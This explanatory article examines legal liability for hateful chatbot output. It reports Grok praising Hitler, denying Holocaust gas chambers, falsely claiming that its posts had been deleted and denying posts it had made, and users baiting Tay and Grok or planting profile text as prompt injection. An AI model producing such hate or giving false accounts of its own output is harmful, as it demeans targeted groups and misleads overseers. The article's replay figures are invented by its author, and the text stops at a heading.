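# Assigning responsibility when a chatbot produces hateful output

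## How a chatbot's words are produced and how the law sorts defects

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Such posts are hateful output, meaning chatbot text that attacks or demeans people for a trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation, or that praises or denies atrocities against them. Hateful output can be legal. When it injures someone, several people and companies may have had a chance to prevent it, and a court has to decide which of them should pay. The court therefore needs to know how the chatbot came to produce the words and whether the law makes anyone liable for that kind of fault.

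### The layers behind a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. Each pick usually involves chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list this instability among the known weaknesses of such systems, along with sensitivity to distracting context and hostile prompts.

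The likelihoods come initially from training data. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit that text, which includes racist forums as well as encyclopedias. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's toxic posts did not surprise him, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. Developers can clean the data, and OpenAI has employed large numbers of often low-paid workers to do it.

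Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training. The developer teaches the model to hold a conversation, keep a certain tone and refuse some requests, using chosen examples and ratings of its answers. This adjusts the same weights but does not remove what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to praise Hitler in almost every conversation may still praise him in an unusual one.

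The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. It is ordinary text. An employee can change it in minutes, with no new training, and the change can reach every conversation at once. It can only work with what training has left behind, though. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative reproduced in *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. (The foundation model is the trained model underneath the chatbot.)

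Many chatbots also search the web or read recent posts, and the software adds what it finds to the model's input. People outside the company write this material, and usually nobody at the company reads it first. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded an example from xAI's own account of Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme about its predecessor. xAI responded by editing the system prompt.

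The user's messages are added to the same stream of text, and a persistent user can strongly influence the chatbot's replies. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to bait Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into praising Hitler. The last stage is the output filter, a separate program that doesn't affect what the model writes but checks each draft reply and can block or replace it before anyone reads it.

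### Who controls the layers

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. The deployer offers a chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the model. The platform is the service where the words appear, such as a social network, and the user is whoever types to the chatbot. The person the words attack may be none of these.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Complication |
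| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Developer | Outsiders wrote most of the text |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Some deployers fine-tune the model further |
| System prompt | Deployer | The developer may add instructions of its own |
| Retrieved material | Deployer chooses whether and where the chatbot searches | Strangers write the pages and posts |
| User's messages | User | The deployer can limit or ban users |
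| Output filter | Developer, deployer or both | The platform may remove a post later |

One company can fill several of these roles. In July 2025 xAI was Grok's developer and deployer and also the parent company of X, so the outsiders who influenced Grok's output were mainly its users and the people whose writing it had been trained on or had retrieved. The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill in the U.S. Senate, allows for this overlap by defining a deployer as a person, "including a developer", who uses or operates an AI system. In other cases, different companies fill the roles. Gabison and Xian describe a market for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a customer) in which most sellers get their model from a separate provider or adapt an open-source one.

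Suppose a shop licenses a language model from a developer, sets it to answer the public on the shop's social media page, and instructs it in the system prompt to be edgy. Users notice and start to bait it. The chatbot publicly posts abuse attacking a named woman for her religion.

### Carelessness and defects

If the person abused by the shop's chatbot sues, her claim will probably fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs that harm other people. In the United States, each state has its own tort law.

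Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. According to Gabison and Xian, a claimant has to show that the defendant had a duty toward her, did not take reasonable care, and so caused her a harm that a court can redress. The evidence is about the defendant's conduct, such as whether anyone at the shop tried the edgy prompt before switching it on, or whether the developer tested how its model behaves when users are hostile.

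Strict liability is liability for a defect without proof that the maker was careless. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out. Above all, she has to prove the defect, because products that work exactly as they should also injure people. A car is not defective just because a bad driver steers it into a shop window.

American judges arrived at strict liability because of mass production, in the history that the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) gives in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. In the nineteenth century an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom she had a contract. Early in the twentieth, *MacPherson v. Buick* opened car makers to negligence claims from drivers and even pedestrians. By mid-century, goods were coming off assembly lines that no customer could inspect, and courts dropped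 the need to prove carelessness in cases like that of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. The manufacturer was in the best position to test for such faults, and it could spread the losses through insurance or prices. The customer, meanwhile, had little hope of proving what had gone wrong inside the factory. That last reason applies with some force to a language model, whose training hardly anyone outside the developer can examine. (Whether a chatbot is a product at all is a dispute of its own, though the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, ruled that a chatbot app could be one, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.)

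The usual starting point for sorting defects is section 2 of the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, "even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. The standard example is a bottle that comes out cracked although its design was sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* gives physically flawed, damaged or incorrectly assembled products as the common cases. Software has no physical parts to break, and copies of a model are normally identical, so a chatbot's manufacturing defect has to be a mismatch between the specification and what went live. For example, the developer's design might send every reply through an output filter, but a botched update leaves the shop's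 chatbot running without one.

A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. A table saw with no blade guard has a design defect even if it was built exactly as designed. A chatbot has one if its developer never planned a filter, although a practicable one existed. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing culpability in AI systems, treats the availability of a feasible, less risky architecture as itself evidence of a defect, and gives content filters trained against hostile prompts as an example.

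A product has a warning defect when it poses a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided, as with a tin of solvent sold without a warning that its fumes can catch fire. A chatbot developer might create such a defect by licensing its model to shops without telling them that instructing it to be edgy makes hateful output much more likely. A notice in the chat window would do little for the person the chatbot abuses, who may never have opened the chat.

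A missing filter is therefore a manufacturing defect if the specification called for it and possibly a design defect if it did not, and the claimant has to prove different things in each case. The distinction led to a new trial in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a Texas case in CALI's collection. A jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle assembly had come apart. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered the new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had asked the jurors only whether some "condition" made the truck unreasonably dangerous. That wording could have covered a bad design, for which Texas requires proof of a safer alternative. For a manufacturing defect, the jury needed to find that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

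An AI system's specification can be hard to pin down. Developers typically code safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content". In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that under the Restatement's definition, every harmful reply that gets past such a measure departs from the design, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safeguards.

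Of the three tests, only the one for manufacturing defects is fully strict. A cracked bottle is defective no matter how good the factory's inspections were. To judge a design or a warning, a court has to decide what would have been reasonable, which is much like a negligence inquiry. The Supreme Court of Iowa accepted this in *Wright v. Brooke Group* (2002), which the legal research service Trellis summarises as endorsing strict liability for manufacturing defects and negligence principles for design and warning defects.

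The same court's trampoline case shows how the difference can defeat an injured person's claim. James Parish tried a back somersault, landed on his head and became quadriplegic. Justice Larson (2006), in *James Parish II vs. Icon Health & Fitness, Inc*, rejected the design claim because Parish had offered no alternative design and had not shown that a trampoline was so unreasonable a product that he didn't need to offer an alternative. The warning claim also failed, because warnings on the trampoline's pad told people not to do somersaults. A claimant who says that the shop's chatbot needed a better filter faces the same kind of argument, even if the name "strict liability" may suggest otherwise.

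### Why courts follow a Restatement

A Restatement summarises judge-made law as numbered rules, so these definitions are not statutes. The American Law Institute, a private organisation founded in 1923, publishes Restatements. It addresses them to courts and describes them as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court", which leaves some room for reform (American Law Institute, 2025). The rules come with comments and worked illustrations, including one about a joke cigar that explodes and sets fire to a man's beard. The Institute's members and its Council approve the rules, comments and illustrations. The notes on sources and cases are the drafters' own work (American Law Institute, *What is inside a Restatement?*, 2025).

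A Restatement rule has no legal force until a court or legislature adopts it, as the Iowa court did with sections 1 and 2 in *Wright*. Courts still rely on Restatements often. *Relying on Restatements*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, counts nearly 10,000 citations, from every jurisdiction in the country. Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements* explains that judges give these texts more weight than other secondary sources because eminent scholars write them. *Relying on Restatements* says courts also rely on them because they look like statutes and judges read them that way, even though the public never sees the full drafting history. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court warned in a separate opinion that modern Restatements were "of questionable value".

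Section 2 is therefore a better guide to how lawyers will frame the argument than to the law of a particular state. Its most disputed part is the requirement of a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted this requirement, although most do weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some form. The vast majority of states had earlier adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, which imposes strict liability for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Courts applying that older rule traditionally ask what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts now consider risk and usefulness as part of what a consumer would expect, so the two approaches overlap despite their different wording.

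There is no Restatement for AI yet. The American Law Institute announced an AI project in 2024, and Geistfeld, one of its two lead drafters, said then that there was not enough case law to restate. The project will instead produce Principles, which the Institute directs mainly at legislatures, agencies and private bodies, and at courts where an area is very new. A draft of the *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was up for discussion on 26 June 2026. It covers bodily injury and property damage. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that defamation and privacy belong to other projects, so the person the shop's chatbot abused would find little in the Principles about an injury to her reputation.

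## Establishing what produced the words

Whichever liability rule a court applies, the woman whom the shop's chatbot abused will have to show where the words came from, and she may have only a screenshot. The shop can claim that users tricked the chatbot, and the developer can claim that the shop told it to be edgy. Almost all the records that could disprove these claims belong to the two companies. Investigators therefore start by saving the records, then build a timeline of what changed and when. If the companies cooperate, or a court makes them, investigators finish with replay tests, in which they run the same conversation many times with one input removed to measure how much that input raised the rate of hateful output.

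### Records to save first

| Record | What to save | What it can help to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | The whole thread with times, including other people's posts and anything since deleted | Whether users baited the chatbot, and who wrote the first abusive words |
| System prompt | The exact text in force, and each change with its author and approval | Whether an instruction encouraged the reply, and who put it there |
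| Retrieved material | Copies of the pages, posts and profiles that the software added to the input | Whether the chatbot copied a stranger |
| Model | The exact version and its settings, including how much chance enters each choice of word | Whether a new model went live at the same time |
| Output filter | Its version, whether it was on, and its result for each draft reply | Whether a safeguard failed or nobody had switched it on |

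This material disappears quickly. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets by its chatbot Tay, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that Scatter Lab, a South Korean company whose chatbot had produced slurs, decided to destroy the chatbot's whole database and model as soon as two official inquiries ended. Both companies had decent reasons, since leaving hateful posts online prolongs the harm and Scatter Lab's users wanted their private messages gone. But a company can keep a copy of a post it takes down. In US litigation, a party that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so a first letter from the woman's lawyer to the shop and the developer would list the records in the table.

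An investigator needs the system prompt that the software actually sent to the model, because the published version may differ. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in May 2025. Two months later it blamed a burst of antisemitic posts partly on a line that, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, did not appear anywhere in the published history. Staff were copying prompts to the site by hand.

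### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

People often ask a chatbot why it posted something vile. The chatbot generates its answer by the same word-by-word prediction that produced the post. It cannot look up its training records or the filter's logs, and in a new conversation it doesn't have the earlier post unless the software retrieves it. Its explanation, though plausible, may therefore be false.

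In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for disinfection. The next day, in a German reply to another user, it attributed the post to a glitch and unfiltered training data and said the post "was immediately deleted and corrected". But according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, the post was still on X at 18:00 GMT two days after it appeared, with a million views. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) found in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* that in other replies Grok denied ever making the claim.

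A chatbot's apology is not evidence that it has been fixed. CBS News reported that in July 2025 Grok produced several admissions that it had misidentified a woman, then returned to antisemitic remarks about her supposed surname, sometimes in the same conversation.

The system prompt is a partial exception, because it is part of the model's input and the model can copy it out. In February 2025, Grok told users that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. It was right, and Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had pushed through an unapproved prompt change. But a recited prompt still needs independent confirmation. When users got a later version, Grok 4 Heavy, to output what looked like its instructions, Willison noted that it might have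 found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search, and that nobody outside xAI could tell.

xAI's staff also post official statements from Grok's account. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) said only that one long apology there "appear[ed] to be" the company's statement rather than generated text. An investigator therefore has to find out who or what wrote each post before giving it any weight.

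### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation, and designed it to learn from the tweets people sent it. Within a day it was denying the Holocaust and calling for black people to be put in concentration camps. The surviving tweets suggest that users asked Tay to repeat some of these statements word for word, and that Tay generated others itself. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) describes how Tay began by echoing trolls and before long produced similar abuse without goading.

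Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The tweets show that many people baited the chatbot, but the claims that they coordinated and that there was one particular vulnerability rest on Microsoft's word, because the company did not disclose the flaw. Outsiders could hardly have identified it, since Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day and, as Scherer observes, bad behaviour may come from thousands of small things learned from many different people, some of whom meant no harm. Hourly copies of the system would have let Microsoft ask each one the same innocent question and see when the answers became hateful.

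Investigators got much further with Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), which Scatter Lab launched at the end of 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It drew more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, along with complaints of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the replies included real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. These details pointed to part of the replies' origin, because those people had submitted private chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk to a dating-advice app from the same company.

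South Korea's privacy regulator then established how the system worked, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021) summarises its findings. Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It had also loaded 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and Lee Luda answered by selecting one of them. Its replies were therefore sentences that real women had typed to someone in private, whereas a language model such as Grok's composes new ones. An investigator with access to the database could search for an offensive reply and find the message it came from.

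A Seoul court reached the same figures in June 2025, in a class action now under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Both the regulator and the court were deciding whether people had consented to this use of their chats, so neither had to decide why the program selected demeaning messages or what users had typed to get them. The source of Lee Luda's words is therefore unusually well documented, but the trigger for any particular slur is not.

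### Grok's "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on many unrelated subjects, and by the next day it was behaving normally. Even without help from xAI, the recorded replies suggest a changed instruction, because the fault started and stopped suddenly and affected so many subjects. Users asking about other matters had not baited the chatbot into talking about South Africa. Training data is an unlikely trigger, since retraining a model takes far longer than a day.

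xAI said as much. Its statement, which Neowin (2025) reproduced, put an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and said that the change had got round the company's review process. That the prompt changed is easy to believe. That nobody in charge had authorised it is xAI's word alone, because the company neither named the person nor disclosed the altered text, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Grok itself told users that its prompt had directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, even when the query was unrelated. This fits the pattern, but it is the kind of recital that needs checking against the internal log. The log would also show whose account made the change and whether anyone approved it, which could matter when a court decides what xAI's intended design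 was.

Grok also cast doubt that month on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* attributes to xAI the explanation that the same unauthorised change was responsible. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien trace that explanation to a post from Grok, and The Decoder (2025) wrote at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If that generated post was the only source, xAI gave no explanation. Comparing when Grok posted the Holocaust reply with when xAI restored the old prompt would be a better test of whether the change was responsible.

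### Grok's posts of 8 July 2025

Far more information exists about the posts in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation is also more detailed, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. Putting it beside the public record gives this timeline:

| Pacific time | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" | Musk's post |
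| 6 or 7 July | The system prompt gains an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Published prompt; reports differ on the day |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update brings back old instructions | xAI only |
| 8 July | Antisemitic posts spread on X | The posts |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | The update has been live for 16 hours and xAI disables the chatbot | xAI for the 16 hours; NPR saw text replies stop that afternoon |
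| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" instruction | Published prompt and press reports |
| 12 July | xAI explains and apologises | xAI's posts |

According to xAI, the update affected code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning software that prepares the input before the model receives it, not the model itself. The company ran replay tests, which it called "multiple ablations and experiments", and picked out three of the revived lines. The first told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. The second told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in its response, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to take its tone from the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech.

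Some of the public evidence fits xAI's explanation well. NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into "recommending a second Holocaust", and a chatbot instructed to match the tone of the thread would be easy to goad. But xAI's statement gave no rates or number of runs, so nobody outside the company can judge how much each line mattered. Outsiders also can't confirm that the lines were there. Willison could not find one of them, the line about offending people, in the published history. Its absence doesn't refute xAI's explanation, because old code could have added the line without changing the published file.

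The "politically incorrect" instruction is the main rival explanation. It was new and public, and NPR's report connected the outburst with it. According to Fortune (2025), the prompt two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority and media, while the new version told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI soon restored a similar instruction, with a demand for "empirical evidence". The company therefore evidently did not consider the instruction the main cause. Even if Grok produced no hateful posts afterwards, that would not rule the instruction out, because xAI had meanwhile taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts.

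The Decoder reported that The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive versions of its published prompts. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The experiment measured political slant, not hatred, but it shows that a few lines of instruction can shift a model's answers substantially without changing all of them.

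It is also possible that a different model produced the words. Harwell and Tiku's *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate* reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected xAI had quietly switched on parts of Grok 4, which it launched that week. Ringer added that xAI had said too little for anyone to be sure. A log of model versions would show within minutes which model was running.

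xAI's account is weakest where nobody baited the chatbot. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston replied that in one of the most widely shared examples Grok started the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread and several users objecting. If Johnston is right, the chatbot cannot have been copying the tone of that thread. The line about not being afraid to offend might still explain the post, and so might retrieved material. In the case of the misidentified woman, users noticed that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. It had tagged an unrelated X account with the surname Steinberg, and NPR traced what looked like the same video to 2021, four years before the floods whose victims the woman was supposedly mocking. Only the retrieval log could show what Grok had read before it wrote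 that.

The times of the earliest posts are also worth checking, because anything antisemitic that Grok posted before 11 p.m. on 7 July had some cause other than the update. TechCrunch places remarks about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" soon after Musk's 4 July announcement.

### Grok's French post on Auschwitz

The post of 17 November 2025 appeared in a thread under a message by a convicted French Holocaust denier. A user asked whether the gas chambers had originally been disinfection rooms, and Grok answered that the crematorium plans showed facilities for disinfection against typhus and that cyanide residues were too small to have come from repeated killings. Both claims are false. The Auschwitz Memorial told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the building plans show gas chambers with openings for Zyklon B, and that a 30 July 1943 SS inventory of every disinfection room in the complex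 does not include the gas chambers.

The company gave no public explanation when Grok later corrected itself, according to Adamson (2025) in *France to probe Elon Musk's Grok*, so the cause has not been established. The argument about residues fairly clearly originates in the Leuchter Report, a discredited text that deniers have circulated for decades. But Grok may have absorbed it in training, retrieved it from the web or X, or picked it up from the thread. The last possibility would be awkward for xAI, which had said in July that it had removed the code that made Grok copy hateful threads.

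Four days after the 17 November post, the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz and got accurate answers. Those answers are little evidence of what produced the post, because the AP asked outside the original thread, which is one of the suspected causes, and the company may have changed the system in between.

### Incidents of 2026

In March 2026, X users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs, and it produced abuse about the Hillsborough and Munich disasters and the death of the Liverpool player Diogo Jota. The posts attacked clubs and their dead rather than a race or religion, but they are a useful comparison because the users' role is clear. One user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast" Jota, according to Gulf News' *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X*. Grok did not reply to some other requests for vulgar comments, and Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football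 disasters 'sickening', says government* suggests that xAI may have blocked certain terms. The filter logs would show whether it had, and whether it did so before or after the posts about the dead.

In August users found that they could put text in their X profiles and ask Grok to repeat it. Grok's replies baselessly accused Musk of a sexual crime and called for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Tay had the same weakness ten years earlier. When the text is in a profile, the user's visible message can look harmless, so a screenshot of the conversation would not show where the words came from. Grok's later explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a chatbot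 will read. That explanation is plausible, but the copied profiles are better evidence.

In the same month, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, gave different advice about different nationalities without needing to be baited. People typed "I'm alone with a" followed by a nationality. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reports that the answer for an African included advice to lock the door and call the emergency services. For a Briton, the answer suggested making tea. Since only the nationality changed, this was a crude replay test, though one with very few runs. Not every result fitted the pattern, as a search about a Haitian produced the sensible reply that nationality made no difference.

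The French publication Next extended the test to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. According to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), all three gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones and flagged Romani people as dangerous. Three companies are unlikely to have written the same bad instruction, so the shared pattern points towards the internet text on which they all train their models. Google agreed that the results were "not what they should be". By 26 August the same searches no longer produced those results, and anyone who had not saved the answers could no longer repeat the experiment.

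### A replay test for the shop

Suppose the shop and the developer hand over everything in the table of records. The investigator sets up the same model version with the same settings and a frozen copy of what the chatbot had retrieved, and runs the conversation 1,000 times. The investigator then runs three more sets of 1,000, each with one thing changed. People who don't know which set each reply came from mark it as hateful or not. The results below are invented.

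| Condition | Hateful replies in 1,000 runs | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything as it was | 80 | 8.0% |
| Without the shop's "edgy" instruction | 6 | 0.6% |
| Without the users' baiting | 20 | 2.0% |
| With the developer's optional filter on | 4 | 0.4% |

The large number of runs matters because chance affects each reply. At a rate of 8.0%, ten attempts would produce no hateful reply about 43% of the time, so a journalist or an engineer who tries the conversation a few times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. Even with 1,000 runs, a difference between six hateful replies and four could easily be luck, and the investigator shouldn't conclude from it that the filter works better than deleting the instruction. The gap between 80 and 20 is far too wide to be luck.

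Deciding what the conversation would have been without baiting also takes some judgement. The investigator has to replace the users' messages with ordinary customers' questions, because deleting them would leave the chatbot with nothing to answer. If the replacements are unusually polite, baiting will look more important than it was. The shop and the developer would have reason to dispute the choice of replacements, because both gain if the users look responsible.

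With those cautions, the test shows that each factor mattered a great deal. Removing the instruction lowers the rate by 7.4 percentage points, removing the baiting lowers it by 6.0, and switching on the filter lowers it by 7.6. These figures can't be read as shares of blame for the shop, the users and the developer, because they add up to 21.0 points and there were only 8.0 to explain.

The total is too high because it counts the same hateful reply several times. Of the 80 in the first set, deleting the instruction would have prevented about 74, removing the baiting 60, and turning on the filter 76, which adds up to 210. If none of these changes ever makes a harmless reply hateful, there are at least 50 replies that any one of the three changes would have prevented alone. Each of those replies required the instruction, the baiting and the missing filter together, so there is no fact about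 which of them "really" produced it.

The size of each effect also depends on which other causes are present. Suppose a fifth set of runs, with neither the instruction nor the baiting, gives a rate of 0.2%. Baiting then raises the rate by 6.0 points when the shop has told the chatbot to be edgy (from 2.0% to 8.0%), but by only 0.4 points when it hasn't (from 0.2% to 0.6%). A lawyer for the shop could correctly say that baiting added 6.0 points, and would quote that figure, while a lawyer for the users would quote the equally correct 0.4.

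Scaling the three effects down to total 100% doesn't solve the problem, because the shares can change even when the shop writes the same instruction and the chatbot posts the same abuse. Scaling gives the shop 35%, the users 29% and the developer 36%. But if the developer had offered two optional filters, either of which would have cut the rate to 0.4% by itself, and the shop's chatbot had run with neither, the same calculation would give the developer 53% and the shop 26%.

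## Finding a harm that the law will compensate

A replay test can show why the shop's chatbot abused the woman, but she must also have suffered an injury for which a court will award money. Many claims over hateful output fail at this step, before anyone argues about defects. A person who feels sick after reading a post in praise of Hitler has suffered real distress, but usually has no legal claim in the United States.

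### What American courts leave uncompensated

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most hateful speech, and it restricts what courts can award as well as what the police can punish. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded the Marine's father $10.9 million, partly for emotional distress. The Supreme Court ruled for the church by eight votes to one, because its members had spoken about public issues from public land. The Court did not doubt that they had hurt him. Some narrow categories of speech fall outside the protection, including serious threats, incitement to imminent violence and many defamatory falsehoods. (Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is a separate dispute, which developers raise mainly as a defence to product claims.)

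A claimant also has to be the person whom the words attack. American courts generally do not let a member of a large group sue over an insult to the group, so one Jewish or Muslim person generally could not sue over a post about Jews or Muslims, who number many millions. *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952) shows roughly how large a group is too large. A book had alleged that models at a Dallas department store were prostitutes and had made sexual insinuations about its saleswomen and salesmen. A federal court in New York allowed the claims of all nine models and of 15 of the 25 salesmen to proceed. It dismissed the claim of 30 saleswomen because the store employed 382 and no reader would take the passage to mean any particular one. There is no fixed limit, according to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, but successful claims have usually involved groups of 25 people or fewer.

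Distress by itself is a weak basis for a claim when the defendant was only careless. Many states require the claimant to have been in physical danger, to have become ill, or both. In *K.A.C. v. Benson* (1995), patients sued over their fear of infection after learning that a doctor who had examined them had HIV. Their fear was understandable, but the Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled against them because they had not been exposed to the virus and so had never been in physical danger.

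The rule is less strict when the defendant acted deliberately or recklessly. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress needs no physical injury, but the conduct must be extreme and outrageous and the distress severe. Courts rarely find that insults alone are enough. Plaintiffs can't easily avoid these limits by suing under product liability, because it mainly covers bodily injury and property damage.

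### What may support a claim

| Output | Possible US claim | Usual difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False factual statement about a named person | Defamation | Proving fault, and showing that readers would take the words as fact |
| Threat against a named person | Assault or intentional infliction of emotional distress | Nobody at the company meant to threaten anyone, and the danger was not immediate |
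| Abuse of an employee at work | Employment discrimination claim against the employer | A few remarks are seldom severe or frequent enough |
| Abuse that makes its target ill | Negligence or intentional infliction of emotional distress | Proving that the words caused the illness |
| Encouragement of someone who then commits violence | Negligence, or wrongful death if the victim dies | The attacker made a choice, and the words may be protected speech |
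| Abuse of a race, religion or other large group | Usually none | No individual is the target |

The employment claim comes closest to compensating for hatred as such. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a worker does not have to show psychological injury if she found the workplace hostile or abusive and a reasonable person would too. But federal employment law makes the employer liable. If an office chatbot keeps insulting a woman for her religion, she could sue the employer that installed it, and would need some other basis for suing the developer.

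Violence is the clearest injury, but it is difficult to argue that a chatbot's output caused it. The closest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a hired killer had followed a manual for contract murder. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, holding that the First Amendment did not protect detailed assistance with a crime. For the purposes of that ruling, though, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. A chatbot developer is unlikely to concede anything similar, and its lawyers would point out that it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

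### Where denial or incitement is a crime

Many European states treat some hateful output as a crime even when it names nobody. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, religion or ethnic origin. It also covers Holocaust denial, at least where it is likely to stir up such hatred. The maximum prison sentence for Holocaust denial is five years in Germany and one year in France. The United Kingdom, outside the EU, has no specific offence of denial, although stirring up racial hatred is a crime there.

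The European Court of Human Rights has accepted laws against Holocaust denial but has been less willing to accept bans on denying other atrocities. In 2015 it ruled that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide a lie.

A criminal offence does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. French prosecutors could pursue a case over Grok's post about Auschwitz without identifying anyone it had injured, but any fine would go to the state. Criminal law can still help injured people indirectly. French law, for example, lets established anti-racism associations join such a prosecution and ask for damages, so there is a claimant even when the post attacks millions of people.

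German civil law gives more protection against group insult. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard a case about posters that called the murder of six million Jews a Zionist swindle. The claimant's Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz. The posters did not name the claimant or his family, but the court held that denying the murders insults every person of Jewish descent in Germany, and it upheld his right to an injunction. In the United States he would almost certainly have lost, for the same reason as the 30 saleswomen.

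### The posts about Will Stancil

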